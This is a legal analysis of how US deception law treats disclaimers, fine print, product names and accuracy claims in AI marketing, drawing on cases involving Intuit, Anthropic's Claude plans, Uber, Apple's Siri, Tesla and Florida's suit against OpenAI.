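The more a disclaimer would surprise readers, the more prominent it must be. A small note about sales tax is usually enough because people expect the tax. But they don't expect a "98% accurate" lease checker to have been tested only on employment contracts, and few would search the small print for that.

A disclaimer may also come too late. In its 1983 statement, the FTC warned that accurate text may not remedy a false headline, because reasonable people may only glance at the headline. It added that a seller who makes first contact through a deceptive practice may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. By then the buyer has spent time on the offer and may have stopped looking at competitors.

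Online, a disclaimer may be on a page that few people open. In its 2013 guide, the FTC told advertisers to put information that is integral to a claim right next to it rather than behind a link. It also told them to label links to other information clearly and check how many visitors click on them. An AI company's server logs could therefore become evidence. If 3,000 of 100,000 subscribers opened a help page containing the disclaimer before paying, the company can hardly argue that the page corrected what the other 97,000 believed.

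People also have to be able to read the disclaimer. *Beats plausibly deceived consumers with Android feature claims* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a suit over headphones in which the small print mentioned "compatible hardware and software" and an iPhone requirement. The small print did not help the seller because it was "almost entirely illegible" and not very clear even to someone who could read it.

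### Intuit's fine print

In its January 2024 opinion against Intuit, the FTC applied these rules to an online product. Intuit's television ads for TurboTax repeated the word "free," and in some it was almost the only word spoken. Intuit limited the free version to what it called simple returns, so about two-thirds of American taxpayers could not use it for the 2020 tax year. The ads disclosed this limit in small print on the screen.

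The FTC found that the fine print in Intuit's ads did not change their message. The print was small and appeared briefly, and the soundtrack contradicted it. Intuit also decided which returns counted as "simple", and viewers could not tell from the word what it covered. Someone who had earned a little freelance income might think her taxes very simple and still have to pay.

Intuit's website explained the definition, but a visitor had to click on the words "simple tax returns" to see it. The FTC held that this explanation could not correct the advertisements that had brought people to the site, and that many visitors would not notice the link or click on it. The Fifth Circuit later set aside the FTC's order without deciding whether the fine print was adequate.

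AI companies are tempted to use words like "simple" because the limits of their products are hard to describe. A chatbot may well be "highly accurate on routine legal questions" as its maker defines "routine", but a café owner with a lease to sign would need some legal training to know whether her question is routine.

### When a buyer has to read on

Federal courts in California apply a related rule, which the Ninth Circuit developed in cases about packaged goods. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), parents sued over a toddlers' snack whose packet showed oranges, peaches, strawberries and cherries. The snack contained no juice from any of them, and its main ingredients were corn syrup and sugar. The court held that a reasonable shopper need not check the ingredient list on the side of a package to correct a misleading claim on the front.

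In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the buyer of a shampoo called "Nature Fusion" lost. The bottle showed an avocado on a leaf, but the shampoo contained synthetic ingredients. The judges thought the name was too vague to promise an entirely natural product. A shopper who wondered what it meant could find out by reading the back label.

A company has a reason to argue that its own slogan is ambiguous, because a court will then consider its fine print. The Ninth Circuit limited this argument in *Whiteside v. Kimberly Clark* (2024), a case about baby wipes. It held that a front label is ambiguous only if reasonable consumers would necessarily need more information before concluding that it makes a particular claim. Having two possible meanings is not enough. Packets that said "plant-based" on the front without qualification were not ambiguous under this test, so the buyer's claims about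 them could proceed. The claims failed for packets that had an asterisk after the phrase and the words "70%+ by weight" also on the front.

Trial judges are still working out when a front label is ambiguous enough for the back label to correct it. Tushnet's *"ambiguity" is taking hold in consumer protection class actions* discusses a February 2026 ruling on Martinelli's apple juice. The front labels said "100% Juice" followed by a phrase about its source, while the back listed ascorbic acid, a preservative. "100%" could describe the contents of the bottle or only the source of the juice. The judge held that having two reasonable readings did not make the label ambiguous in this sense, because it could still deceive an ordinary shopper who felt no need to check the back.

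Tushnet agrees that the test should be whether the shopper needs to check, but she dislikes the vocabulary. A claim is unambiguous in competitors' suits under the Lanham Act if it has only one meaning, yet in consumer suits a label with two meanings can apparently be "unambiguously deceptive". She expects these conflicting definitions to confuse people and would rather ask whether a label is enough to convey a specific false message without further checking.

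Her version is easier to apply to AI. "98% accurate" could mean 98% on a published test or on the customer's own questions. The number looks complete, so many buyers would see no need to read a methods page, and the page should not help the company much. "Your thinking partner" is so vague that a buyer who wants to know how often the chatbot errs has to look further. Under this rule, companies have some room to combine a vague slogan with detailed small print, although a plaintiff who relies on such a slogan also has to overcome the puffery defence.

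The FTC has an advantage over private plaintiffs when a claim is ambiguous. In FTC cases, judges in the Ninth Circuit follow a 1975 decision that advertising should be construed against the advertiser if people could interpret it in a misleading way. The same ambiguous sentence can therefore count against a company in an FTC case, while in a private suit the court can expect the plaintiff to have read the help pages.

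### Anthropic's "5x or 20x more usage"

The ambiguity rule has now come up in a case against a chatbot company, *Kahn v. Anthropic*, decided in part on 6 November 2026. Two subscribers are suing over how much use of Claude they bought. Much of the case depends on an asterisk, and it does not concern whether Claude's answers are right.

Anthropic sold a Pro plan for $17 to $20 a month, a Max 5x plan for $100 and a Max 20x plan for $200. On its sales pages, it offered "5x or 20x more usage than Pro". The multiples applied to each five-hour session. Subscribers also had weekly limits, which were not 5 or 20 times higher on the Max plans than on Pro.

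Kahn (2026), in *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief*, alleges that Anthropic's own emails reveal the difference. When the company announced weekly limits in July 2025, it told each group of subscribers how many hours most of them could expect with a model called Sonnet 4. Pro subscribers could expect 40 to 80 hours a week, Max 5x subscribers 140 to 280, and Max 20x subscribers 240 to 480. (A week has only 168 hours, but people can run several copies of Claude at once.) Each group received only its own figures, so no subscriber could compare the plans. The lower figures give these results:

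| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly hours if the multiple applied | Weekly hours in the emails | Multiple of Pro | Monthly price per weekly hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 40 | 40 | 1 | $0.50 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 200 | 140 | 3.5 | $0.71 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 800 | 240 | 6 | $0.83 |

Anthropic also advertised that the Max 20x plan saved 50%. That would be correct if the multiples applied to the week, because an hour would then cost 25 cents on Max 20x and 50 cents on Max 5x. But based on the hours in the emails, an hour costs the most on the most expensive plan. For Opus 4, a more capable model, Kahn calculates that Max 20x gave only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much as Max 5x, at twice the price.

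The session multiple could still be correct. Suppose, in invented units, that a Pro subscriber can use 1 unit per session and 22 units a week. A Max 20x subscriber gets 20 units per session, as advertised, but a weekly limit six times Pro's gives her 132 units a week. The Pro subscriber can fill 22 sessions, while the Max subscriber runs out during her seventh. Each full session uses about 15% of her weekly limit, which is consistent with Kahn's allegation that one fully used session consumed 15% of his.

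#### The asterisk

Anthropic argued that its terms clearly referred to per-session use and that the plaintiffs could reach their reading only by "impermissible leaps", according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Anthropic* (2026). It also pointed out that claude.com disclosed both session and weekly limits. On one of the main sales pages, an asterisk after "more usage" led to a note. Kahn quotes the relevant part of the note at the foot of the sales pages as "Usage limits apply."

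Magistrate Judge Alex Tse was not persuaded. According to Justia's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, he reasoned that because customers pay by the month, they could plausibly understand "20x more usage" to mean 20 times more per month. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as finding Anthropic's explanation of the multiples "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages".

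According to the complaint, the words "usage limits" in the note linked to a page of tips on managing usage, which linked to an article about the Max plan. Kahn says that even that article did not define "session", and that a customer could subscribe without opening either page.

The note also failed to tell buyers that the multiples applied only to sessions, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) explains. A careful buyer who read "Usage limits apply" would learn that her plan had a ceiling, but she could reasonably suppose that this ceiling was also 20 times higher than Pro's. The asterisk on the baby wipes worked better because it led straight to the missing figure on the same side of the packet.

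Bodenburg, who expected 205 GB of Apple storage, lost because Apple's plan descriptions stated the total for each plan. Anthropic advertised a multiple of usage without saying what period it covered, and the plaintiffs inferred the period from how the company charged them. Online comments suggest that this mistake was common. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* quotes one user who believed he was getting 20 times the weekly usage "because weekly usage is what I'm paying for", and learned otherwise from a Reddit post.

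#### What Tse left open

Judge Tse let the claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract proceed. He also rejected Anthropic's argument that a Claude subscription is neither a good nor a service under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act. If other judges agree, buyers of chatbot subscriptions can sue for damages under that statute. The other plaintiff, Solomon Smith, can proceed with his claim under the Act, but Kahn has to add detail showing that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes.

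Tse dismissed the claims under California's two other consumer statutes and a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during a billing period. He allowed the plaintiffs to amend their claims, and Radar Digital gives the deadline as 2 December. Tse had already found the advertising plausibly misleading, so the two statutory claims presumably failed for other reasons.

The judge ruled on a motion to dismiss, so Anthropic can still offer evidence about how customers understood the offer. It might argue that people who spend $200 a month on Claude are heavy users who know about session limits. Kahn had been a Pro subscriber for more than six months before he upgraded to Max 5x in January 2026, and he moved to Max 20x in April. The plaintiffs can answer that Kahn learned about Pro's limits by using it, but not about the ratio between the plans. A copy test among Pro subscribers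 could settle most of this dispute.

In November Anthropic replaced Max 20x with Ultra, a plan also priced at $200, which it advertises as ten times Pro's weekly capacity. Radar Digital reports that the company now describes the $100 plan as five times Pro's capacity per session and per week. The new descriptions include the unit, so they need much less explanation. An AI company could do the same for accuracy claims by advertising "98% of the errors in our test set of shop leases" instead of "98% accurate", although customers would then want to know what the test set contained.

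### Uber's three qualifiers

The FTC and 22 states are suing Uber, and in April 2026 another judge of the same federal court, Jon Tigar, ruled on three of the company's claims about Uber One, a $9.99 monthly subscription for rides and deliveries. He considered where Uber had placed the qualification to each claim and did not reach the same result for all three (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

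Uber offered a "$0 Delivery Fee on eligible food, groceries, and more". Orders qualified only if they met a minimum value and came from participating shops within a certain distance, and customers had some trouble finding out which orders qualified. Judge Tigar dismissed this part of the FTC's case because the word "eligible" was a clear qualifier. Even if people did not know which orders qualified, he reasoned, "no reasonable consumer would assume that all orders do so" (quoted in Tushnet, *FTC mostly succeeds in avoiding dismissal of claims against Uber*).

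Uber also promised that members could cancel at any time without additional fees. According to the complaint, anyone who cancelled in the 48 hours before renewal had to pay for another period. Uber warned of this in fine print, but not before the checkout screen. Tigar let the claim proceed because the promise had appeared earlier without the warning, and he doubted that fine print could change the overall impression.

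The third claim was that members save $25 every month. Uber explained next to it that $25 was an average, and wrote on the cancellation screen that members "could" save that much. Tigar accepted both qualifications. But the savings did not account for the subscription fee, and Uber disclosed this only to members who were leaving. New customers might reasonably assume that Uber had already subtracted the fee, so Tigar refused to dismiss this claim too.

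The word "eligible" was effective because nobody could read Uber's offer without seeing it, whereas Anthropic's note was an inch or two away and read as a routine reminder. Still, "eligible" told customers only that some orders would not qualify. That was enough to defeat a claim that Uber had promised free delivery on everything, but it would not have defeated a claim that Uber led people to expect free delivery on most orders when almost none qualified.

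A chatbot company might advertise "accurate answers on supported topics." No reasonable buyer would think the product supports every topic. But if a buyer asks questions about a topic the company lists as supported and the chatbot is wrong a third of the time, the qualifier "on supported topics" does not address her complaint.

### What "can make mistakes" corrects

Tigar's remarks on "could" also help interpret the standard warning that an AI "can make mistakes". He wrote that "could" communicates a possible but uncertain outcome, relying on his earlier ruling that "can" indicates that a result may happen, not that it typically or always does. This reading helped Uber but may not help an AI company, because it means the warning tells users only that mistakes are possible, which is equally true of a chatbot that errs once in 10,000 answers and one that errs once in three.

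A disclaimer's legal value depends on the claim it accompanies. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as "hallucination-free" but warns that it can make mistakes. The warning contradicts the claim, and a seller cannot cure a false claim by contradicting it in smaller type. If the company instead advertises "98% accurate", the warning is consistent with the claim, since a product that is right 98% of the time makes mistakes in the other 2%. A buyer who reads both statements carefully will still believe the figure is 98%, even if it is really 82%.

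A warning protects a company most when the company has made only general claims. If the advertising presents a chatbot as a helpful assistant for business, and a user says she took this to mean she could rely on every document it drafted, a clear warning that it makes mistakes is a good answer. It would be a good answer to part of Craddock's case against OpenAI if she saw it before she subscribed. She would have to show that OpenAI led her to expect a certain standard of work and that the warning did not change that expectation.

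#### Before buying, or only in the chat window

Someone who subscribes after seeing a television advertisement may not see the warning under the chatbot's text box until she has paid. Under *Removatron*, each advertisement is judged on its own, so in an FTC case that warning would not make a misleading advertisement lawful.

AI companies have a better argument about timing than Uber or Intuit, because many of their customers start with a free version. A person who has used a free chatbot for six months has been shown the warning hundreds of times before she pays. Subscribers also renew every month, and a private plaintiff who renews after reading the warning will find it harder to show that she relied on the original advertisement. These facts help the company less if she subscribed for a feature that the free version lacks, such as a tool that reads whole contracts, and the company advertised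 a separate accuracy figure for that feature.

Users may also not read a disclaimer that is on the screen. The text under the chat box stays the same whether the user asks for a limerick or the dose of a medicine, so after a week she learns nothing new from it. One factor in the FTC's 2013 guide is whether other elements of a page distract from a disclosure. In a chatbot, the main distraction is the answer, which is new every time and usually fluent and confidently worded.

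#### How often, and how badly

"Can make mistakes" doesn't tell users how likely an error is or how serious it would be. "Check important info" is more informative because it prompts them to consider how serious an error would be, but they still have to estimate how likely one is. A person who believes that the chatbot misses a problem in one of every 1,000 leases may sensibly decide not to pay a lawyer $400, since a mistake that would cost $5,000 then has an expected loss of only $5.

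If the AI is wrong about one lease in eight, the expected loss is $625, and a lawyer is cheap by comparison. But the warning is also consistent with a lower error rate, so a user who believes errors are rarer has not ignored it.

A company that makes only general claims about its product can fairly defend a general warning by arguing that no company could give an honest error rate for a product that answers everything. This defence is weak if the company has advertised 98% accuracy, because the test that produced that figure also produced a 2% error rate and a list of the errors.

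### Three warnings about a lease

In the café film, the words "98% accurate" fill the screen above a small notice that AI can make mistakes. After the owner signs, the narrator could add a more specific warning: "In our tests it missed a serious problem in one lease out of eight. Have a lawyer read yours." Or the company could put all its warnings in its terms of service.

Companies put warnings in their terms, and some are surprisingly good. An archived version of Anthropic's terms warned that an answer can be seriously wrong even when its precise details make it look right. This accurately describes why hallucinations fool people and is far more informative than "can make mistakes". The terms also told users not to rely on any output without independently confirming it. But few customers read such documents. Kahn reports that a person creating a Claude account had to tick a box agreeing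 to the terms, with no indication there that the terms covered accuracy.

Agreeing to terms can bind a customer in a contract dispute, and disclaimers have a separate role in defamation and negligence cases. But in a deception case, the tribunal asks what impression the advertising left, and a disclaimer that almost nobody read does not change that impression. A company that told every customer in its terms not to rely on any output, but showed a customer relying on it in an advertising film, would also have to explain the contradiction.

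A copy test can compare the warnings. In the earlier hypothetical test, 45% of those who saw the café film believed that the chatbot was reliable enough to sign without a lawyer, against 20% of those who saw it without the signing scene. The 45% had already seen the small notice. To find out what the notice does, researchers would show further groups the same film without it and the film with the spoken warning. Suppose the results are:

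- no notice: 48%
- small notice: 45%
- spoken warning with the error rate: 24%

The small notice corrects 3 viewers in 100. The spoken warning corrects 24 in 100, which brings the film within 4 points of the version without the signing scene. With 200 people per group, the margin of error for the 3-point difference is about 10 points, so the company could not show that its notice had any effect. It would need about 2,100 people per group to reduce the margin to 3 points. Groups of 200 would be enough to show a clear difference between the small notice and the spoken warning.

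A company might well decide it would rather drop the signing scene than broadcast that its product misses one lease in eight. Either choice satisfies deception law, which requires companies to avoid leaving a false impression but seldom to advertise their failures.

### Whether warnings change what people do

A copy test measures what viewers believe about the product. Customers can become more suspicious of a chatbot without getting better at deciding which of its answers to trust. This weakens another argument a company might make, that its warning makes customers more careful when they use the chatbot.

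Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts them all. A warning then makes her suspicious, and she rejects 10 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones. She now follows 10 wrong answers instead of 20, but she decides correctly in 75 cases out of 100 instead of 80. A company could cite the drop in wrong answers followed as proof that its warning works, even though its customers were worse off.

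A warning attached to a particular answer could be more useful, because the user would know which answer to check. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were less confident in answers whose wording expressed uncertainty. But models are only moderately good at detecting which of their answers are wrong. If a chatbot flags only half of its wrong legal answers, users may assume the other half are safe because they have no flag.

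Warnings inside answers can also be hard to prove, because a company can change them whenever it updates its model. If a company defends a health claim by arguing that its chatbot tells people to see a doctor, it would have to show that the version the customer used did so.

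## AI features and product names that promise more than the product does

A company can make a claim without stating a figure, by showing the product at work, as in the café film, or through the product's name. Apple faced a class action over advertisements that showed its Siri voice assistant doing things it could not yet do. Tesla has faced a class action and a state licensing case over how it described and named its driver-assistance software.

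### The Siri that Apple advertised in 2024

In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its newer devices, including a much more capable Siri. Clarkson Law Firm's *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed for the buyers in *Landsheft v. Apple*, quotes Apple's examples of what Siri would do. For instance, a user could ask "When is Mom's flight landing?", and Siri would find the flight and check it against live tracking. In September, when the iPhone 16 went on sale, Apple began running commercials in which the actor Bella Ramsey used the new Siri. In one, Siri recalled the name of someone Ramsey's character had met months earlier.

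The phones did not have the new Siri, and in March 2025 Apple announced that it would be late. Peter Landsheft sued on 19 March. The buyers allege that Apple had no working version when it ran the commercials and no reasonable basis for thinking it could deliver one with those phones.

In June Apple had described what Siri "will be able" to do. Such a promise is not deceptive merely because the product comes late, but like any other objective claim it needs a reasonable basis, such as a working prototype and a realistic schedule. The commercials are harder to defend because they showed the feature working.

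In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled on a television commercial that appeared to show a shaving cream softening sandpaper so well that a razor scraped it clean at once. The "sandpaper" was a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it. The cream could soften real sandpaper, but only after about 80 minutes. The Court held that the hidden mock-up was deceptive in itself, because viewers believed they were watching actual proof. It accepted that an advertiser may film mashed potato in place of ice cream that would melt under the lights, as long as the advertiser does not use the potato to prove how good the ice cream looks.

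The makers of the café film could probably cut out the minute the chatbot takes to read the lease, unless the film also advertises the chatbot's speed. But if a copywriter wrote the chatbot's answer, the film would be misleading in the same way as the plexiglass demonstration.

Even a genuine recording can mislead, because a language model may answer the same question well on one attempt and badly on the next. Suppose the chatbot catches the dangerous clause in 60% of attempts, and the film crew records five. The chance that at least one succeeds is

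1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

A company could broadcast unedited footage of its product succeeding even though the product fails two times in five. Viewers would probably take that success as typical, so the company needs to know the success rate before it airs the footage.

### "Available now" and its footnotes

The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, opened its own case about Apple's launch. Apple had written "Available Now" at the top of its Apple Intelligence web page, above descriptions of tools for making images, a link to ChatGPT, notifications sorted by importance, and the new Siri.

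Apple released these features in stages. The first Apple Intelligence software came out on 28 October 2024, more than a month after the phones. The image tools and the ChatGPT link followed on 11 December, and the sorted notifications on 31 March 2025. When the National Advertising Division closed the case on 10 April, the new Siri had still not been released. In its decision, *Apple Intelligence* (2025), the division read the page without a consumer survey, which so plain a phrase as "available now" hardly needed, and concluded that the phrase covered everything listed underneath.

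Apple replied that it had disclosed the timing. A footnote beside each claim led to a line at the bottom of the page that read, "Some features will become available in software updates in the coming months." Apple also pointed to its press releases and a support page that listed the current features. The division rejected all of these disclosures because the line was small and far from the claims, the press releases and support page were elsewhere on the web with no link to them, and the disclosures contradicted the words at the top of the page. Quoting one of its earlier decisions, the division wrote that when a product is "less available than available", the limit belongs in the main claim.

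During the case, Apple put a sentence in bold under each description of the new Siri: "This feature is in development and will be available with a future software update." The division accepted this wording. Availability is easier to qualify than accuracy, since one short sentence can tell the buyer everything she needs to know about whether a feature is available. But the new sentence could help only later customers, not someone who had already bought an iPhone in October.

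The division found that Apple's original page wrongly conveyed that the new Siri was available, and that Apple's availability claims for the other features were unsupported when it first made them. It did not assess the video demonstration of Siri, because Apple agreed to drop it permanently. The buyers' complaint therefore overstates the decision when it says the division found Apple's iPhone 16 marketing "false and misleading". Apple disagreed with the findings about features it had since released but said it would follow the recommendations.

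Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) notes that consumer class actions over exaggerated AI claims are still rare, while the division and regulators have handled many cases about them. The law firm thinks plaintiffs' lawyers have noticed those cases.

### Apple's defences

Clarkson Law Firm's *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the best account of Apple's defences, even though the firm opposed Apple in the case. Lawyers who ask a judge to approve a settlement have to explain why they might have lost, and the motion does so at length.

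Apple argued that it had said from the outset that the features would arrive over time. This is a reasonable answer to someone who followed the June announcement closely, but a weaker one to someone who saw only a commercial during a football game. Hardly anyone would take "the coming months" to allow for a delay into 2026.

Apple also said it had delivered more than 20 other Apple Intelligence features, so the missing ones might not have been material. The buyers cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which the upgraded Siri was the Apple Intelligence feature that interested prospective buyers most. The survey weakens Apple's argument, but it does not show how much Siri mattered compared with the camera or the battery. Apple is probably right that people buy new iPhones for many reasons unrelated to Siri, though that matters more to how much money the buyers lost than to whether Apple misled them.

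No judge ruled on these arguments. Apple moved to dismiss the case in September 2025, also arguing that the buyers had not properly alleged that they relied on the advertising. The two sides finished their briefs on 3 December and five days later agreed in principle to settle. Apple agreed to pay $250 million. *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Apple admitted no fault and said the dispute concerned "the availability of two additional features".

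Judge Noël Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026, but it does not yet have final approval. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that she was not ruling on the merits and that the settlement was not an admission of liability. Buyers have until 21 December to file claims, and the final hearing is on 24 February 2027 (Lake, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, 2026).

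### What a price premium is and how to prove one

The buyers' main theory was that Apple's claims about Siri had raised the price of the phones. If so, everyone who bought one overpaid, including people who never use Siri. Lawyers call the overpayment a price premium.

The theory is popular in class actions because nobody has to ask millions of people what persuaded them. But the plaintiffs have to prove that the challenged claim, and not something else about the product, caused the higher price. They also need a method that measures the overpayment for the whole class. The Supreme Court held in *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013) that the method must match the legal theory. If a court finds only one of five advertising claims misleading, the plaintiffs cannot use a figure for the combined effect of all five.

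Steven Gaskin, the buyers' survey expert, used choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in features and price. Researchers then use a statistical model to estimate from those choices how much each feature is worth. If people are as likely to choose a phone with the better assistant at $1,110 as an otherwise identical phone at $1,049, the better assistant is worth $61 to them. Gaskin compared phones that included "Basic Siri" with phones that included "an AI Enhanced Siri" and estimated a premium of 5.5% of the price.

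The economist Colin Weir applied this percentage to Apple's sales. The average price was about $1,110:

37,078,131 phones × $1,110 × 5.5% ≈ $2.26 billion

That is $61.06 per phone. The $250 million settlement is about 11% of the total.

Apple could have challenged this estimate because a feature's value to buyers can differ from what it adds to the market price, which also depends on what the seller would accept. Apple could also have argued that the Siri claims had not raised the price at all, since the cheapest iPhone 16 launched at $799, the same as the iPhone 15 a year earlier. The buyers would have answered that Apple would have had to charge less without those claims. A consumer survey alone cannot settle that dispute.

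The label "AI Enhanced Siri" is also broad. Apple had delivered some Siri improvements, such as the link to ChatGPT. If survey respondents counted those as part of an enhanced Siri, the 5.5% includes features that buyers received.

Apple's most serious objection was that it would deliver the missing features later at no charge, which it said would eliminate the damages. The buyers' lawyers took the risk seriously because a federal judge had refused to certify a class against Hewlett-Packard, reasoning that after a software update the buyers "now have just what they paid for". That reasoning goes too far for a product people replace every few years, because someone who keeps a phone for four years and waits two of them for a feature has lost about half the feature's use, or roughly $30 of the $61. Apple later released the assistant as Siri AI, and by November 2026 it was testing daily limits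 on free use, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026).

#### Who gets the money

Five of the named plaintiffs objected to the settlement because some buyers' claims were worth much more than others', and asked the judge to consider dividing the class into groups. Wise disagreed, writing that the Siri features had the same value on every eligible phone. Her reasoning fits poorly with Gaskin's model, in which the premium is a percentage of the price. Under that model, the buyer of a $599 phone overpaid by $33 and the buyer of a $1,199 phone by $66.

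Each claimant will receive the same amount per phone, normally $25, or up to $95 if few people file. Claimants must say that they expected a new Siri feature when they bought the phone and did not get it. Lake reports that in November the buyers' lawyers told the court that claimants would probably receive the full $61.06 or more.

An 11% settlement could pay some owners everything they allegedly lost because the owners of most eligible phones would receive nothing. If the judge awards the full $70 million the lawyers may seek, about $174 million will remain after fees and other costs. That is enough to pay $61.06 per phone on 2.85 million phones, or about 8% of those eligible.

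#### A premium for accuracy

Someone who sues over a chatbot's advertised accuracy would need a different comparison from Gaskin's, because the chatbot does part of what the company promised. Suppose the company sells it for $20 a month as "98% accurate" and the true figure is 82%. The survey should compare what people would pay for the same service described as 98% accurate and as 82% accurate. If the 82% version would sell for $17, each subscriber overpaid by $3 a month, and 500,000 subscribers overpaid by $18 million a year. A survey that compared the chatbot with one that could not read leases at all would overstate the overpayment.

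The company could respond that several rival chatbots also cost about $20 regardless of what they advertise, so its accuracy claim did not affect the price. This could be a strong defence. A plaintiff might have a better case over a more expensive plan that the company sells specifically for its accuracy.

### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla sold driver-assistance software under the names Autopilot, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Drivers had to supervise all three during the years these cases cover.

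The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend the licences of car makers and dealers for misleading advertising, accused Tesla in July 2022 of misleading the public with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and with statements on its website. Tesla's website also warned that the current features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The department argued that this warning contradicted the names and so could not correct the impression they gave. Courts generally treat contradictory disclaimers the same way. A warning in the owner's manual would be even weaker, because few people read the manual before they buy the car.

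Tesla answered that the department had known about the names for years without objecting, and that constitutional free speech protections covered them. Defenders of "Autopilot" also point out that an aircraft's autopilot needs a pilot to monitor it, but a car buyer may know less about aircraft than a pilot does. In the case about biodegradable plastic, the popular meaning of "biodegradable" counted, even though scientists used the word differently.

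In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative law judge's decision that both names were misleading. It held back the licence suspensions to give Tesla time to comply. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it would not suspend the licences. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding.

Tesla had already renamed its more advanced package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Adding a qualifier to a misleading name is an old remedy. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), a company sold coats called "Alpacuna" that contained no vicuña wool. The Supreme Court told the FTC to consider whether a qualifying phrase would be enough to prevent deception before banning a valuable trade name. Like "eligible" in Uber's offer, "(Supervised)" is hard to miss. But "full self-driving" and "supervised" arguably contradict each other, and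 if they do, even a prominent qualifier may not be enough.

#### Which buyers saw the claim

The class action began with Thomas LoSavio, who paid an extra $8,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that a few months earlier he had come across two statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, one about the cars' hardware and the other about how far a Tesla could travel without a human in the driver's seat.

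In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed two groups of Californians who had bought Tesla's Full Self-Driving package between October 2016 and July 2024 to sue together. Most of the later buyers could join only if they had opted out of Tesla's arbitration agreement. Lin had to decide whether the buyers had seen the same claim. Tushnet (2025) explains in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* that Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising but reaches buyers through its website, which it reinforces with social media, sales events and Musk's own posts. According to Gullapalli (2025), Lin thought many buyers had probably seen Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving.

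Lin refused to certify a class of people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025) reports her reasoning that the package's main qualities did not depend on full self-driving, so the self-driving claim was immaterial to the decision to buy it. By the same reasoning, subscribers to a chatbot's basic plan may not have a deception case over a false claim about a legal tool that only the premium plan includes.

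Tesla appealed, and on 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out Lin's order, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. The court agreed with Tesla that there was no proof that all the class members had seen the hardware statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling does not mean that the statement was true, or that Tesla's warnings corrected it. A warning to watch the road would address a different claim, because it concerns what the current software can do, while the hardware statement concerned what the car would be able to do after future updates.

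The decision could make class actions against AI companies considerably harder. These companies also advertise through launch videos, executives' posts and web pages that they often rewrite, so two people who subscribed a month apart may have seen different claims. The lawyers in the Apple case had listed Apple's many non-traditional advertising channels among their risks, and they signed their settlement five months before the Tesla ruling. A government agency avoids this problem because it does not have to show which consumers saw the claim.

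#### When a product's name is a claim

A misleading product name makes it easier for private plaintiffs to show that they saw the misleading claim. If the café owner's chatbot is called "Lease Lawyer", every subscriber has seen that name, whichever advertisement brought them to the website.

She would still have to prove what people understand the name to mean. A copy test could compare the current sales page with the same page under a neutral name, such as "Lease Reader". Both groups would see the same description and small print, so the net difference would measure what the name adds.

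Companies can fairly reply that many names are only suggestive. Apple calls the help desk in its shops the Genius Bar, and nobody takes the name literally. "Genius" is ordinary puffery here because it names no task the staff might fail to perform. "Full Self-Driving" and "Lease Lawyer", however, each name a task the product might fail to perform. The maker of "Lease Lawyer" could rename it "Lease Lawyer (Draft Review)", but a customer who recommends it to a friend will probably leave out the qualifier.

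## Suits alleging that general chatbots are sold as more reliable than they are

Unlike "Full Self-Driving", the name ChatGPT doesn't describe a task that the product might fail to perform. Anyone who argues that OpenAI oversells ChatGPT's reliability therefore has to point to the company's advertising. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has probably made this argument in the most detail. His complaint of 1 June 2026 is mainly about children, suicide and violence, and *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit, describes it as a case about safety. But 18 of the complaint's 309 paragraphs deal with how OpenAI has advertised ChatGPT and how often it is wrong.

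As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on whether a company deceptively advertised the accuracy of a general chatbot. Judge Tse's November decision against Anthropic was about how much usage Claude subscribers had bought. The only significant ruling so far in Florida's case against OpenAI seems to be about which court should hear it. OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one count depends on a federal law about children's online privacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as...*. Florida, which had sued only under state law, called the move "preposterous". In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

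### What Florida alleges

OpenAI's "Generations of Farming" campaign, which began in 2026, promotes ChatGPT for running a 2,000-acre family farm, including recording harvests, making planting maps, diagnosing crop problems and keeping business records. Another campaign shows a family that makes tamales using it for coding, pricing, mechanical faults, staff matters and advice on public speaking. Other advertisements show it helping with recipes and car repairs. The Florida Attorney General's Office also cites social media posts that it says encourage people to trust ChatGPT with their health care.

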